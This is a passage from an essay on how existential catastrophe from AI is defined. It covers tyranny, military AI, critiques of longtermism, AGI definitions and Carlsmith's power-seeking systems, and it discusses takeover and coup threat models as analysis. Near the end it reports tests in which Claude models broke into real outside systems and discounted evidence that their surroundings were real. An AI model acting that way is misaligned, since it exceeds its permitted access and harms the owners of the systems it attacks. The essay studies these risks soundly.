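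Caplan's best-known estimate, quoted in a later post (Econlib, 2008), is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. A tyranny that fell after a thousand years would be an immense disaster, but it might still be endurable in Bostrom's terms. Caplan's figure therefore implies that the chance of a *permanent* tyranny starting in that period is at most 5%, and it could be much lower. He made the estimate long before today's AI existed, so he might now give a different number.

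Caplan also warned that people who want a world government to protect them from global catastrophic risks could be helping to bring about something worse. Hadshar considers the same tradeoff for AI. A single developer would have no competitors to race against, and a single world power would have nobody to fight. But she argues that the struggle to become that power could make governments and companies take greater risks. A country that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance might attack while it still could. Hadshar also argues that some measures, such as audits for hidden objectives, help against both human and AI takeovers.

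### Military AI as a risk factor

Such an attack could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The war would still be what Ord, in *The Precipice*, calls an existential risk factor, because it would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, just as smoking raises the chance of death by causing disease.

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much of the total risk would disappear without it. His main example is war between great powers. He estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that roughly a tenth of it would disappear if people knew that the great powers would stay at peace. Great-power war would then account for between one and two percentage points of existential risk. He put the chance of nuclear war directly causing an existential catastrophe at only about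 one in a thousand. On his numbers, most of the danger from war comes from what it would lead people to do, such as building worse weapons or abandoning cooperation on other threats.

Military AI could be a risk factor in several ways. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, so a commander who wants to massacre civilians no longer needs willing soldiers. A government that risks no soldiers of its own may also go to war more readily. Bostrom's 2002 scheme classes genocide as terminal but local, and the use of autonomous weapons would not change that classification. Such a massacre could still raise existential risk if it drew other powers into a war or showed a ruler that he could crush a revolt without human troops.

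Speed is a separate problem. If two armies let AI systems respond to each other's movements, a skirmish could become a battle before either side's leaders could intervene. Something similar happened on the US stock market in May 2010, when automated trading helped drive prices down sharply and back up in about half an hour. The exchanges canceled the most absurd trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be reversed.

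People who watch for a nuclear attack may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A system that passed such warnings straight to the launch forces would have bypassed his judgment. AI could also reduce the danger, for example by recognizing when sunlight on clouds has fooled a satellite, as happened in 1983.

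Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person can disagree with the AI system. If a president has five minutes to decide and the system estimates a 97% chance that an attack is real, the president may have formal control but very little basis for overruling it. Davidson and colleagues imagine a related danger in a coup, where most officers rely on the same AI adviser and a few plotters hack it to tell all of them simultaneously that the army supports the coup and has already won.

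A rough calculation shows how differently the definitions treat these dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war this century, and a 2% chance that such a war would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Nuclear war then contributes 0.2 percentage points of existential risk. If military AI raised the chance of war to 15%, that contribution would rise to 0.3 points. Military AI would therefore add only 0.1 points to the risk of existential catastrophe, but five points to the risk of a global catastrophe.

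### Geist's argument from 2015

The nuclear security researcher Edward Moore Geist thought that fear of superintelligence was drawing attention away from this kind of danger. In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), a review for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "mostly a distraction" from the problems that real AI was creating. He argued that AI could threaten human survival without being smarter than people, simply by making the technologies behind older threats "faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

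His main example was a US program to develop drones that hunt submarines. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. If cheap drones could find the submarines, a government might fear losing its missiles in a first strike and so have a reason to fire them early in a crisis. The drones could be good at searching the sea without having general intelligence or goals of their own.

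Geist also argued that superintelligence was impossible in practice. Researchers in the 1970s had found that a program's power came more from its knowledge than its methods of reasoning, and by the end of the 1980s they had shown that reasoning over more knowledge could take exponentially longer. He concluded that machines would gain less and less from additional computing power and data. That conclusion has held up poorly. He found it hard to believe, for example, that an AI could "crack the protein folding problem", as in one of Bostrom's scenarios. Five years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins with high accuracy, though it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades working out by experiment, which fits Geist's point about knowledge.

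If superintelligence is possible, the nuclear danger is no longer a reason to ignore it, since both dangers could be real. Geist's argument about limited AI still holds, because it never depended on his forecast about superintelligence. He called nuclear weapons an existential risk that humanity already faces. Under the extinction definition, that is true only to the extent that a nuclear war might kill everyone, and most of the harm that worried him would not count.

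Another of Geist's arguments, which he made against Bostrom's hopes for friendly AI, bears on permanent dictatorship. He argued that a program that invents new concepts has to translate its goals into them and can't guarantee that the goals keep their meaning. He cited EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules and won a national war-game tournament two years in a row. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, eventually had to limit its ability to modify itself because some of the changes were harmful. If advanced AI systems drift in this way, a dictator could not rely on them to preserve his aims for ten thousand years, though the aims that replaced his might be no better for people. Davidson and colleagues cite later work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argue that AI as capable as humans would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values indefinitely. A dictator's AI might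 avoid EURISKO's problem by keeping an unaltered copy of its original instructions and checking later versions against it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over two uses of obedient AI: mass surveillance of Americans and killing without a human decision. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic would let the military use its Claude models in war but not for either of these, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for every lawful purpose. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

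On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic over its designation as a supply chain risk. She found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it couldn't punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms. Anthropic had a separate, narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

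Neither side was arguing about existential catastrophe, but Anthropic's two limits cover much of what a dictator would need: a way to watch everybody, and weapons that fire without a soldier's consent. The dispute was also an early test of a safeguard in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contract terms would be hard to remove, since a government can't rewrite them without the supplier's agreement, but the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Such terms protect the public only if every company with good enough AI insists on them, or if a legislature makes them law.

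One argument for the Pentagon's side doesn't depend on trusting any particular president. If the head of a private company decides what the army may do, voters can't remove that person the way they can remove a government. Davidson and colleagues themselves consider company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties. A law imposing the same two limits would avoid this problem, because neither the president nor a chief executive could change it alone.

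In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the statement bound neither country. A similar promise covering all military AI could make accidental escalation less likely, and would make it harder for AI systems to seize power through the armed forces. It would do almost nothing to prevent a dictatorship, because an army of robots that obeys one man is under human control, and so is a surveillance system that reports to him. To guard against dictatorship, an agreement would have to specify how many people must consent to an order and who may refuse it.

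### Dictatorship, nuclear war and massacre compared

The control definition is hardest to apply to an AI-backed dictator. His rule counts as permanent disempowerment under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but not as disenfranchisement under Bales's, because one person still directs civilization. Bales's definition gives an odd result if the dictator dies and his AI systems continue to carry out his wishes. Humanity then becomes disenfranchised because no living person is in charge, though the dictator's subjects may notice no difference.

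On the broad definition, whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on how good life under the regime would be. Hadshar mentions several reasons why it might be tolerable: AI could make even powerless people rich, a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents, and he might sincerely want to improve the world. She does not find these reasons very convincing, because people who seize power tend to have other bad traits and nobody could hold them to their promises. But if the future under such a ruler were worth 60 on the earlier scale, his takeover would not be an existential catastrophe, even though he had permanently taken away everyone else's say in that future. Greaves's case of the dictatorship with an escape hatch shows that a takeover by a much worse ruler would still be one, even if there were a small chance of overthrowing him.

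Whether a nuclear war with survivors counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether civilization recovers. Greaves includes a war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilization ever emerging again. According to research that Grey and Segerie cite, such a collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The survivors would have lost most of what people can do today, but nobody would be ruling over them, so "collapse" is a more natural term for this than "loss of control".

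| Event | Human extinction | Loss of most of the future's value | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, worldwide AI-backed dictatorship | No | Yes, if the future under it is worth little | Yes, if people in general must keep some influence; no, on Bales's reading, while a living person is in charge |
| Nuclear war with survivors | No, unless the survivors later die out because of it | Only if civilization never recovers | No, if the survivors govern themselves |
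| Autonomous-weapons massacre | No, unless it kills everyone | No, unless it leads to a much larger and lasting loss | No, unless it helps to make someone's rule permanent |

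## The case against organising AI risk around existential catastrophe

Some critics think it is a mistake to organise work on AI around existential catastrophe, a concept that can exclude a nuclear war killing hundreds of millions of people. They also object that the concept depends on values few people share, that nobody has explained how AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and that AI companies profit from the fear of one.

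### Whose idea of potential?

Cremer and Kemp, who worked in existential risk research at centers in Oxford and Cambridge, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's founders built their own ideals into its central term. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in using technology to become more than human. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) illustrates longtermism with someone who gives more weight to the probability of extinction than to building a hospital.

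Few people hold all three beliefs. Bostrom's 2013 paper nevertheless counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Someone who cares more about freedom or equality than about productivity might consider those billion years a great success.

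Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to defend longtermism, is harsher. Torres writes in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) that "potential" means subjugating nature, maximizing economic productivity, replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species and filling the universe with simulated people. Adding up so many future lives produces strange comparisons. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Bostrom called even the worst disasters in history "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres argues in *Against longtermism* that putting humanity's potential above everything else is itself dangerous, since a leader who believed that trillions of lives depended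 on him could excuse almost any crime.

The excuse comes from the rule that one should maximize expected value whatever the means, and that rule isn't part of a definition of existential catastrophe. People can count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe and still refuse to murder anyone to prevent it. Torres cites a sentence in which Bostrom gives reducing existential risk the top four places on a list of priorities, but leaves out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians".

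People who worry about existential risk also don't have to favor growth. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, considers ecological collapse an existential threat and suggests that the wisest response might be to reduce humanity's technological power and return to small farms. Even people who want to settle the galaxy have a reason to go slowly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that extinction could make humanity lose every galaxy, in reply to those who say that each year of delay loses one. It recommends slowing AI development until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts MIRI, which sees technological progress in AI as a mortal danger, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees technology as a source of moral progress.

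Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition avoids Bostrom's commitment to technology, since "value" in it means whatever people care about. Someone who rates a billion years of simple life at 95 out of 100 need not call that future a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that writers who leave "value" undefined still tend to assume the same ideals. Ord's book, for instance, dwells on space settlement and warns of a world whose people "completely renounce further technological progress". Ord also wants humanity to make itself safe before deciding, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without knowing what that potential is.

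This is a good objection to using "potential" for difficult choices, but it matters less for extinction, which would end nearly every future that anybody wants. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree extinction is bad. They recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which societies are worth having. Researchers could largely do this even for dictatorship, since they could estimate the chance that a regime lasts a thousand years without agreeing on how bad those years would be.

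Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens, perhaps in deliberative assemblies, to help decide which risks are worth taking. They think it very unlikely that such a group would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. That is probably true, but the group can't include people not yet born, and its members may care too little about them.

### An outcome without a mechanism

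Two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the researcher Sebastian Benthall responded to Marks's phrase about extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divided the risk into three parts:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, such as an epidemic. E, the exposure, is the value of whatever the hazard threatens. V, the vulnerability, is how much of that value people can expect to lose if the hazard occurs. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody releases an engineered virus, that it threatens all eight billion people, and that it has a 10% chance of killing them all. The expected loss is then 800,000 lives a year. (These numbers are invented.)

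In Benthall's view, people who warn of extinction from AI are clear only about who is exposed, which is everyone. "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, and people disagree about which systems it covers. When someone describes how everyone might die, the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear arsenal. Virologists and weapons experts would have to establish whether either could kill everyone, and he doesn't think AI researchers have done so. If such a virus is possible, people might eventually make one without AI. He therefore finds it odd that the warnings cause more alarm about AI than about underinvestment in epidemiology or nuclear disarmament, though he supports regulating AI too.

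He also asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction. Greaves's examples of unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny are reasonable answers, but they don't solve his problem, because each has a different exposure. If AI systems dominated people without killing them, the loss would be freedom. To estimate the vulnerability, researchers would have to study how people have dominated one another, who would pay to run the AI systems, and whether people could sabotage their supplies of energy and computer parts.

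Cremer and Kemp make a similar criticism of existential risk research in general. They say researchers in the field look for "the one hazard to kill them all", whereas disaster researchers ask how several hazards and weaknesses in society combine. They also suspect that AI ranks higher among the risks because evidence about it is scarce. Climate scientists have data that limit what they can plausibly predict, but nobody can yet rule out scenarios about AI systems that don't exist.

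In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues listed the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They argued that AI was in no position to do any of these. It depended on people to mine metals, make chips and build power plants, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. Automating the whole supply chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. Kulveit and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that people would intervene, which is that any company or country that stopped automating might lose to one that didn't. The supply-chain argument also doesn't apply to a terrorist with an engineered virus, who wouldn't need an automated economy.

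Benthall's formula can show why AI matters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. If AI made the release of a deadly virus ten times as likely, the expected loss in the example would rise from 800,000 lives a year to eight million. Better vaccines that cut vulnerability to a tenth would bring it back to 800,000. Choosing between controlling AI and improving vaccines would also require estimates of what each would cost. AI could matter even if someone would eventually have invented the virus without it. If AI brought the virus forward by twenty years and good defenses took fifteen years to build, the defenses might not be ready in time.

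The formula works less well for an intelligent opponent. An AI system trying to disable humanity, unlike a volcano, might look for the weakest point in our defences. If people secured every virus laboratory, it could try nuclear weapons, or something nobody had thought of. So it makes sense to treat the AI as the hazard and try to control it directly. This argument assumes that AI systems would pursue power at humanity's expense, which Thorstad disputes.

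People have sometimes been right to act before they understood a mechanism, but nobody has evidence about extinction from AI comparable to the physician John Snow's evidence about cholera. In 1854 London officials removed the handle of a water pump in Broad Street because Snow had traced cholera deaths to it. Most doctors didn't accept his theory that water spread the disease, and Robert Koch's work on the cholera bacterium was about thirty years away, but Snow had a record of who had died and where they got their water.

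*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much a benevolent planner should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, given that AI might also make everyone much richer. It concludes that reducing the risk is worth paying for even if the probability is low. Richards and colleagues compare reasoning of this kind to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. But the comparison only works if the probability is tiny or the loss infinite. Gowers's calculation needs neither, since it uses a 0.1% reduction in risk and the world's present population. People can still reject it if they doubt that anyone could achieve such a reduction. Benthall's criticism still has force here, because if nobody knows how AI would kill people, it is hard to know which precautions would prevent it.

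### Who gains from talk of extinction

O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that fear of AI serves the companies building it. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, says executives who warn about superintelligence present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", the only people responsible enough to build it. In his account, investors then accept enormous valuations for companies without a reliable profit, and questions about workers or biased software look trivial beside the end of the world.

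In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suggests three more motives. Rich companies can afford to comply with strict safety rules that would keep new competitors out. A product powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to replace a company's staff. And if China would otherwise build it first, the government has a reason to award defense contracts.

O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had lost confidence in his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. This is good evidence that commercial interests can defeat a board created to restrain them, but much weaker evidence that warnings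 of extinction attracted the money.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. Numerical predictions were common, but the articles barely covered the money, computer chips and political decisions that AI depends on. Only one explicitly examined the interests and power of the big technology companies. Bareis and colleagues argue that these companies promote the idea of human-level AI to raise their own value, and that talk of extinction already influences policy. For example, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech in September 2023.

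The review shows what scholars have ignored, but it doesn't measure whether companies benefit. One of its own examples suggests they may not. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made developers legally liable for some harms. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues also credit Andreessen with helping to make existential risk central to American policymaking, which is surprising because he favors faster technological progress.

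Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction increases investment and found none. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also note that many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement were academics and others who didn't share the executives' financial interests. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, so there is some reason to be wary of this paper too.

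The critics have interests as well. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among those who wanted to focus on AI's current problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Some insiders may also believe what they say. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the companies' irresponsible behavior more on a sincere commitment to futurist ideas than on profit, though he thinks OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have played a part.

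A motive to exaggerate weakens a warning as evidence of danger but doesn't make it evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that executives would warn of a real danger 90% of the time and an imaginary one 60% of the time, because warnings are good for business. Their warning should raise the estimate to only about 14%. If they would warn of an imaginary danger only 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 67%. LaBossiere adds that even people who lie about the danger may be right by accident. He thinks that if a man insists the project in his house might blow up the street, his neighbors should stop it unless they know he is wrong.

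Governments can exploit fear of extinction too. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers use emergencies to escape normal limits on their power. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp worry that a similar fear of new technologies could justify proposals like one Bostrom has discussed, in which every citizen wears a device with cameras and microphones and officials watch the recordings.

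Bostrom's and Ord's definitions partly protect against this, since they also count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suggest that some scholars may prefer to study only extinction. If those scholars advised a government, they would need another way to take the loss of freedom into account, such as the democratic assemblies that Cremer and Kemp recommend.

### Present harms

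Talk of extinction could still do damage even if everyone who warned about AI were honest. O'Sullivan contrasts hypothetical superintelligence with the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates, and with Palestinians whose neighborhoods automated weapons target. He believes governments increasingly focus their attention and rules on future systems while protections for workers fall behind. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, for the view that stories of an AI takeover hide the economic and computing power that a few companies already have.

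Richards and colleagues argue that this might happen because legislatures can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing. They object to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They compare it to the danger of an asteroid strike, on which societies spend relatively little because the probability is low. But they don't want all research on extinction to stop, and they accept that studying how AI systems manipulate people would be useful now.

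Experiments can test whether warnings about extinction take attention away from other harms. Richards and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that concentrating on extinction may get in the way of dealing with known harms but "the converse is not true". This doesn't follow from limited attention. If a legislature can pass only one AI law this year, passing one on biased hiring software rules out one on engineered viruses, and vice versa. Their better argument is that work on present problems might also prevent extinction, whereas work on hypothetical ones might help nobody.

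Many present and future dangers have the same causes. A company that nobody can inspect could hide a model that is biased or secretly loyal to particular people, and outside auditors might catch either problem. The concentration of power that worries Whittaker and Zuboff could also help a few people establish the permanent rule that Davidson and colleagues fear. For writers who count permanent rule of this kind as an existential catastrophe, limiting concentrated power now is part of preventing one.

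Other measures reduce one problem but worsen another. If a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, outsiders can study its biases and small firms can compete with large ones. But if the model later proves able to help someone make a deadly virus, nobody can recall every copy. Richards and colleagues cite limits on such releases as an example of how a rule meant to prevent extinction could reduce transparency and protect monopolies. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would have to judge how likely it was to lead to such a virus and how much the public would gain from openness.

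## Which systems count as the AI in AI risk

A regulator deciding on releases must also decide which systems to cover, and people disagree about which kinds of AI could cause a catastrophe. Some critics say that nobody has built genuine AI yet, so warnings about extinction are premature. "Genuine" might mean that a system understands what it is doing, that it can do nearly everything people can, that it outperforms people, or that it makes plans and acts on them. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any scientist, but can do nothing else and makes no plans.

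### Understanding

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer can literally understand language and have other mental states. "Weak AI" is the more modest claim that computers are useful for studying the mind because they can simulate its abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the thought experiment Searle used against strong AI in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the book to send back correct answers, and they assume he understands the questions. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program, since it only does what the man does. One reply is that the man resembles a single neuron in an English speaker's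 brain, which doesn't understand English even though the speaker does.

In 2014 Searle used the same argument against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that such computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle thought a machine could set out to destroy people only if its malice were real, and that its malice could not be real without consciousness.

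MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replies that Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice. An AI that was very good at planning and prediction might treat people as resources or competitors whether or not it felt anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explains that an AI whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, an AI told to maximize a factory's output, with no instructions about the river next door, might fill the river with waste to save a few dollars.

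Searle accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight. Even if he was right about understanding, his argument doesn't rule out a massacre, a coup or an engineered pandemic. It is more relevant to how bad a takeover would be. Greaves counts the replacement of humanity as extinction unless the successors are sentient. If running a program never produces consciousness, a civilization of computer programs would contain no experiences. Many people would consider such a civilization worthless, so Searle's view gives them a reason to worry more about AI successors.

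No improvement in AI could refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because the man in the room already gives perfect answers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also a sceptic, made a claim that is easier to check. He wrote that people would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools. Nobody knows how to measure a lizard's intentionality, but if Brooks was predicting what AI would be able to do, he was wrong within about a decade.

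### Breadth

The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually refers to AI with a broad range of abilities. Mark Gubrud coined it in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's charter also requires an AGI to be highly autonomous and to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

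Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions of AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate an AI by what it can do, whether or not it is conscious or has been put to use, and they leave out physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult on most of them, and higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally better performance than any human. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging, and said nobody had yet built a competent AGI.

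*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a fixed standard: AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The total score is divided equally among ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90% but zero for this ability would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

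Morris and colleagues had warned that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the well-educated-adult standard for its precision but points out that it doesn't settle whether an AI that performs only when prompted would qualify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, also draws on human psychology to propose a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

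The gradual disempowerment argument depends on AI's breadth of ability more than any other catastrophe argument does, because people keep their bargaining power as long as the economy needs them for something. Even a perfect AGI score would not be enough to remove that power, because the test leaves out physical skills the economy needs, such as an electrician's. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labor obsolete. They also name several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. This table uses their definitions, but the catastrophe arguments in the last column are not theirs.

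| Kind of AI | What it can do | Catastrophe argument it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Extinction through a terrorist's virus |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defense networks | Collapse after an attack, or a coup using hacked weapons |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself | A takeover by AI that no longer needs people |
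| Recursive AI | Do all AI research without human help | A rapid rise to superintelligence, or secret loyalties passed from one model to the next |
| Replacement AI | Do almost every task better and more cheaply, including physical ones | Gradual disempowerment, or a dictator who needs no workers |

Morris and colleagues expected most existential dangers to appear at their top two levels, and thought that risks below the "expert" level would come mainly from human actions. But AI at the lower levels could still contribute to an existential catastrophe. For example, an AI that was good at virology but weak at other subjects could help someone release a virus that killed everyone. Morris and colleagues make a related point, that an AI which mastered chemical engineering before it learned ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

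### Superiority to humans

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" only for an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". ControlAI's definition is stricter and requires a system that can outperform any person, company or nation at any task. An AI could be better than every individual scientist and still do worse than a laboratory employing ten thousand of them, although the AI's owners might close that gap by running many copies of it. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to choose between standards like these.

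ControlAI also describes superintelligent systems as "unstoppable" and says that humans would most likely lose any competition with one. This follows almost directly from its definition, since a system that beats every nation at every task would also beat them at war. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a system, which is the disputed question.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and Hubinger's estimate both depend on AI being superior to people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die because nobody could outwit the AI. Someone who accepts their reasoning also needs to know how soon superintelligence would follow AI that merely matched people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply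 than people, and to estimate how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions after that. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. On those figures, a society would probably have roughly human-level AI for years before it had to deal with anything like Bostrom's superintelligence.

### Agency

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires neither AGI nor superintelligence. He is worried about systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. An AI has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the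 world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense, but it has information only about the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request counts as agentic planning only if the AI chose what to write in order to promote an objective. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

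Agency matters to Carlsmith because it makes a failure harder to contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An APS system with the wrong objectives might work against people trying to stop it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how harm from an AI that doesn't seek power would become existential before people noticed and corrected the problem. The argument that AI could take over therefore depends more on agency than on breadth. Carlsmith doesn't treat his three conditions as sufficient for danger, and he has "yet to hear a good capability threshold that is both necessary *and* sufficient".

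In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems either didn't plan or lacked strategic awareness, and he gave a 65% chance that developers would be able to build APS systems by 2070. AI has since become much better at planning, and agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and expected them to require at least an "exceptional" AGI. In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things unprompted. Companies evidently started selling autonomous agents before there was agreement that AI had reached a particular level of general intelligence.

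Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Today's chatbots can explain why more computing power would be useful to an AI, but that doesn't show that they use this knowledge when they plan. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned and found no attempt to conceal it. The incidents are strong evidence that AI can plan and carry out attacks in the real world, but only weak evidence of power-seeking, because the models were pursuing tasks people had given them.

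### When people supply the plan

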